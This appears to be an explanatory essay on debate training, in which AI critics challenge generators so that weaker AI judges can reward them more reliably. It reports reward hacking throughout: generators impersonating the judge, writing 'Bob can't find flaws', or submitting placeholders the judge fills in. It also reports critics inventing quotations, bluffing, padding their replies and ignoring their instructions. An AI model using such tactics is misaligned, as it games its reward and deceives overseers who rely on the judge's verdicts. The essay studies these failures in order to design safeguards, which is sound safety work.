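Without a critic, the generator learned to write the judge's verdict into its own solutions. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text impersonating the judge or an opponent. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In one problem, a boss puts letters numbered 1 to 9 on a secretary's pile during the day, and the secretary always types the top one. By lunch, the secretary has typed letter 8. The problem asks how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. The generator answered 128, one for each set of letters from 1 to 7 that could still be on the pile. This assumes that the secretary always types letter 9 first after lunch. In fact, letter 9 may already be finished, or it may arrive at any point in the afternoon. If $k$ earlier letters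 remain, there are therefore $k+2$ possibilities instead of one, and the total is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{7}\binom{7}{k}(k+2)=704.$$

The generator's solution included the comment "Bob can't find flaws". Bob was the team's name for the critic, but no critic took part in that run. The judge repeated the argument and accepted the answer.

When training included a real critic, this kind of hacking did not appear, although the generator still took shortcuts. In one case, its answer depended on a cubic equation having three positive roots. The critic pointed out in a few sentences that the equation had only one real root at the chosen value, and the judge rejected the answer. An objection like this helps a weak judge because it identifies one step to check.

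Other objections were less useful. The critic learned to quibble about ambiguous wording, which occasionally won it a few votes but rarely a majority. Its instructions were to confirm correct solutions, which it often did early in training but rarely did by the end. It behaved the same way when instructed to give only the strongest evidence against the solution, so the reward had overridden the original instruction.

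Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, argue that the critic can be allowed to lie if this produces a better generator. After training, the developer keeps only the generator's first answer and discards the rest of the debate. The argument doesn't apply when a conference or developer uses the debate to choose between finished papers, because then the verdict has to be right.

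A more accurate form of judging is not necessarily harder to hack. In *DeepResearch RewardBench*, models were much better at ranking reports when they compared them side by side. But when Kenton and colleagues rewarded whichever of two solutions the judge preferred, the generator hacked that reward faster than the ordinary one. They also found that the generator's skill at persuading the judge carried over to new problems more readily than its mathematical skill did. They suggest that the judge has much the same weaknesses whatever the problem, so the generator might learn to hack from only a few questions on which hacking works.

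### Limits on length and unproved results

In preliminary runs without a length limit, the critic wrote increasingly long replies and won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for long text. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy collapsed. The critic also benefits from going second, because it can tailor its attack to the solution while the generator has to prepare for any attack.

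The main runs therefore limited the critic to 50, 100 or 150 words and deducted points for exceeding the limit, which did not apply to its private reasoning. All three limits gave similar results, though with 150 words the critic used more bold text and emphatic language and occasionally dominated. Kenton and colleagues think that without a restriction like this, hacking by the critic is probably the default outcome.

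A word limit on critiques of research papers could exclude good objections as well as bad ones. A critic can report in 50 words that a number doesn't match the logs, but it may need several paragraphs to explain why a control experiment doesn't rule out another cause. A developer could instead limit the critic to one objection and not count supporting files toward its length.

The judge's prompt also allows the generator to use standard undergraduate facts without proof. But if the generator relies on an advanced theorem, paper or competition solution without giving a complete proof, the judge must mark the answer as incorrect. The prompt includes a warning that the generator may cite results that don't exist. This rule applied with and without a critic, so it can't explain the difference between the two.

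A judge of research papers can't adopt this rule unchanged, because papers have to rely on other people's results. It could instead give a citation no credit until the generator has produced the supporting passage.

The team also made the judge much weaker by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. The critic then learned to bluff, inventing quotations and falsely claiming that the generator had misread the problem, and the judge often believed it. Letting the generator reply made the judge's verdicts more reliable, and the generator became nearly as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and a single critique. In preliminary experiments with the normal judge, adding a reply didn't help.

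### Critics that learned spurious objections

Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained a generator and a critic on mathematics with a weaker judge. The generator's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to hack the judge. It repeatedly used emotive language to call solutions incomplete or inadequate, whether or not they were right, and the judge rejected correct solutions increasingly often. In the longer version of the debate, the critic sometimes agreed with the solution at first and attacked it in its last turn, when the generator could no longer answer.

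The generator could improve while the judge got worse because critic objections that lower every score by a similar amount still leave correct answers scoring higher than wrong ones. The generator loses this training signal only if the objections eliminate that difference in scores.

The judge may have held up better at DeepMind for several reasons. Kenton and colleagues point to the difficulty of the task. Wells and colleagues limited their model's reasoning to 768 tokens to leave room for improvement, because the model could already solve most of its problems and the judge could already assess them. If most solutions are right, a critic rewarded for defeating them has few real errors to find. DeepMind's strict word limits may also have helped. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, and the main results of Wells and colleagues come from a single random seed.

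### When a critic gives the judge a usable advantage

A developer can test whether a critic helps before training anything. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), stronger models solved programming problems and visual logic puzzles, and weaker models judged the solutions. In the baseline, the stronger model argued for its own answer unopposed. In the debate, a critic also said whether it agreed and why, with no reward for disagreeing.

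The score in the table is macro-F1, which averages the judge's performance on right and wrong answers, so a judge can't score well by accepting every answer. The last column gives, first without a critic and then with one, the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had worked through the problem itself.

| Generator and critic / judge | Task | Change in score with a critic | Judge checked for itself |
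|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points | 67%, 53% |

The last two changes are within the margin of error. The first falls to 7.3 points with a simpler judge prompt, and Elasky and colleagues treat that figure as the safer estimate.

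They conclude that a critic must provide a *usable advantage*, meaning that it is better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and that the judge treats its statements as claims to check. Both conditions held in the three pairings that improved. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's statements instead of checking them.

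In all five pairings, the larger model was better at checking solutions than at producing them, but it helped as a critic only when it also checked them better than the judge did.

Where the critic helped, the share of wrong answers the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct answers it rejected changed little. Reducing false positives matters most for training, because each one rewards a wrong answer. A single critique produced almost all of the gain, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

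Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. In a later update, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the team added a mathematics task and said instead that debate helps once the judge is above a certain level of ability. A more capable judge may also be more likely to check objections, so both descriptions could fit the same evidence.

The three studies also measure different things:

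| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues | Elasky and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they trained | Generator and critic | Generator and critic | Nothing |
| What the critic gains from | Votes against the answer | A verdict against the answer | No training reward |
| Room to improve on the task | Substantial | Little, until they limited the model's reasoning | Substantial |
| What happened to the judge | Its verdicts stayed informative for much longer | It rejected more correct answers | It improved in three of five pairings |

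A critic that helps in a test like the one by Elasky and colleagues could still start raising spurious objections once training rewards it for winning. A developer therefore needs to repeat the test during training, using the current version of the critic.

Researchers also disagree about whether the critic needs training. Kenton and colleagues found that preliminary runs with frozen critics did no better than the judge alone. But they cite Gould and colleagues, who imitated training by selecting the best of many outputs and found that optimising the critic as well added little. The results may differ because training can develop new behaviour, while selection can only find behaviour the critic already shows occasionally.

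### A committee of judges for research ideas

The experiment closest to research writing used several judges and no opponent. *Debate as Reward* (Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to propose methods for answering research questions. The questions came from papers accepted at ICLR 2024 and NeurIPS 2025, with the solutions removed. An idea earned a reward of 1 if it was judged to match the method in the paper's abstract, and 0 otherwise. The team chose this reward because language models detect similarity more reliably than novelty.

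The team tried more than fifty judge prompts, and the model exploited many of them. Some exploits were familiar, such as very long or vague ideas. In the strangest one, the model wrote a placeholder such as "... the answer part ..." instead of an idea. The judge had the research question and the target abstract, so it filled in the missing idea while reasoning. It then compared its own idea with the abstract, found a good match and awarded full marks.

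Earlier, writing its own answer first made a judge harder to fool, but here the judge was fooled because it mistook its own answer for the submission. The team responded by instructing the judges to end the discussion if they saw a placeholder. A simpler safeguard would be to have one model extract the proposed method before another sees the abstract, and to set the reward to 0 if there is no method to extract. The judge could also quote the part of the idea that matches each part of the abstract, and a program could check that each quotation comes from the submission.

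The team compared judges on 177 ideas that seven experts had labelled by majority vote. Precision is the share of accepted ideas that the experts also considered a match. A single judge reached a precision of 0.85, and a committee with only one analyst reached 0.906. The final version, with two analysts who discuss the idea and an evaluator who decides, reached 1.00.

That perfect score is based on few acceptances. The final judge's recall was only 0.30, so it missed 70% of the ideas it should have accepted. Its reported accuracy of 0.78 implies that about 56 of the 177 ideas were real matches, and the judge accepted about 17 of them. A judge with a true precision of 0.85 would get all 17 right about 6% of the time.

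The team also chose this judge after trying dozens of prompts and 13 committee designs on the same labelled ideas, which makes a lucky perfect score more likely. Committees with two, four and six analysts all scored 1.00, but one with three scored 0.962, a difference of about one false acceptance. The team ran each judge five times, but on the same ideas, so the repeats add little evidence about how the judges would perform on new ones. New ideas from late in training would be a better test, because by then the generator would have had time to find the final judge's weaknesses.

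Low recall is less harmful than low precision here, because failing to reward a good idea slows learning, while rewarding a bad one teaches the model an exploit. But if the judge tends to miss good ideas of a particular kind, such as those described in unfamiliar terms, training will discourage the model from proposing them.

The team calls the exchange between its analysts a debate, but unlike the DeepMind method, it has no trained opponent for the generator and no reward for an analyst that finds a fault the others missed. All three judges are copies of one frozen model, GPT-OSS-120B, and all are meant to reach the right verdict. An early version had a separate critic, but the team replaced it with the second analyst. In the team's published example, discussion made the judges more lenient. One analyst proposed rejecting an idea because it lacked several details from the abstract, but the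 other convinced it that those details were secondary.

### An idea can match a paper and still fail

If the reward is for resembling a published abstract that the generator never sees, the generator can't copy the abstract or raise its score by confidently claiming novelty. But the judge tests only whether the proposal is close to what other researchers did. An equally good method that nobody has published would get no reward. An idea that matches gets the full reward even if the published method works only on the datasets its authors chose.

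Salimi and colleagues also asked experts to rate ideas for 30 open questions from PhD candidates from 1 to 5. The trained model scored 3.43 for novelty, compared with 2.83 for the original model, and 3.38 for expected effectiveness, compared with 2.93. It scored slightly lower for feasibility, at 3.13 compared with 3.29. The trained model wrote ten ideas per question and picked the one it considered most novel, so part of the gain in novelty may come from selection. The experts judged the written ideas, not the results of carrying them out.

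### Giving a critic of papers something to find

None of these studies trained a critic against a model that writes research papers, so applying debate training to papers is an extrapolation. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou studied another form of debate training, again on tasks with verifiable answers. Elasky and colleagues call research ideation a long-term goal but haven't tested it, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton leave tasks without clear right answers to future work.

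Research papers differ from mathematics problems mainly in where the evidence of a fault is. In a mathematics problem, the critic can find a faulty step by reading the solution. A paper with an invented main result may contain no contradiction, and a critic that reads only the paper then can't detect the invention any better than the judge can. The auditor that Luo and colleagues tested did little better than guessing until it could read the code and logs. By the standard of Elasky and colleagues, a critic with only the text would offer almost no advantage on such faults.

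The critic would still have an incentive to object. Suppose the judge alone accepts 80% of papers that report a strong result, whether or not the data support it, and three in four of these papers are unsupported. The table compares a critic that can only voice suspicion with one that can read the logs.

| | Judge alone | Critic with text only | Critic with logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported papers accepted | 80% | 50% | 75% |
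| Unsupported papers accepted | 80% | 50% | 10% |
| Critic's average reward | – | 0.50 | 0.74 |

Without an effective critic, the average share of votes against these papers would be 0.20. The text-only critic raises it to 0.50, but the generator still gains as much from an unsupported result as from a supported one. The generator gains more from a supported result only when the critic has the logs. A critic that wins more often isn't necessarily helping, so a developer should separately measure how much its objections lower the scores of good papers and bad papers.

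A text-only critic can still help with faults that are visible in the text. Dycke and Gurevych found that automatic reviewers miss gaps between a paper's results and its conclusions, and a critic could point these out much as DeepMind's critic pointed to a missing root. For other faults, it needs access to more than the paper:

| Claim in the paper | What the critic needs | What it should show the judge |
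|---|---|---|
| A cited study supports the sentence | The full text of the study | The passage that contradicts the sentence |
| The new method beats the baseline | The original logs and result files | The logged values, with the run and metric |
| The experiment followed the stated procedure | The code and configuration | The lines that do something else |
| The reported run is typical | A record of every run | The runs that the paper leaves out |

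The judge must be able to open these files too. Otherwise, it can't check what the critic says about them, and the critic may invent a log entry as easily as the generator invents a result. Some debate experiments already handle this problem with certified quotations. *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes a setup in which debaters argue about a short story the judge hasn't read, and support their case with quotations certified to be from the text. For a paper, a program could fetch the passage, log entry or lines of code that the critic names and show them to the judge.

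A critic could still mislead the judge with a genuine quotation, such as a log entry from a test run that the paper never claimed to report, or a sentence that the cited study later qualifies. The generator should therefore be allowed one reply, also limited to evidence that the program can fetch. This adds a round of judging, but DeepMind's experiment with the weaker judge suggests that a reply is worthwhile when the judge is easily swayed.

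### Paying for confirmed objections

A critic with access to the evidence can still make false objections. A developer could reduce the incentive to do so by basing the critic's reward on whether a check confirms its objection, rather than on how the judge votes. If the critic claims that a number differs from the log, a program or a second model can compare the two. A confirmed objection lowers the paper's score and adds to the critic's reward, while a refuted one reduces the critic's reward.

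DeepMind's experiments suggest that a critic may learn more easily when it is rewarded for classifying solutions correctly itself than when it is rewarded for persuading the judge of the right verdict. The team froze the generator and trained the critic with the answer key under each reward. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well under the first reward but improved only slowly under the second, perhaps because the judge's votes were noisy or because the judge rarely changed its verdict.

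With this change, the rewards no longer add up to a constant, which creates new risks. A critic rewarded for every confirmed objection might report dozens of trivial faults, so its reward should depend on how much each fault matters to the paper's conclusions. The generator and critic might also both gain if the generator left easy faults for the critic to find, especially since one model plays both roles. The generator's penalty for a confirmed fault should therefore be at least as large as the critic's reward.

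Some objections can't be confirmed this way. The files may show that an experiment ran as described, while the critic argues that a different control would have been more informative. The judge then has to decide which side is more convincing, and there is no answer key for checking whether it is still right. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a stronger judge, kept out of training, to monitor such cases. Expert reviews of a small sample would be a more independent check, since a stronger model may share some of the training judge's preferences.
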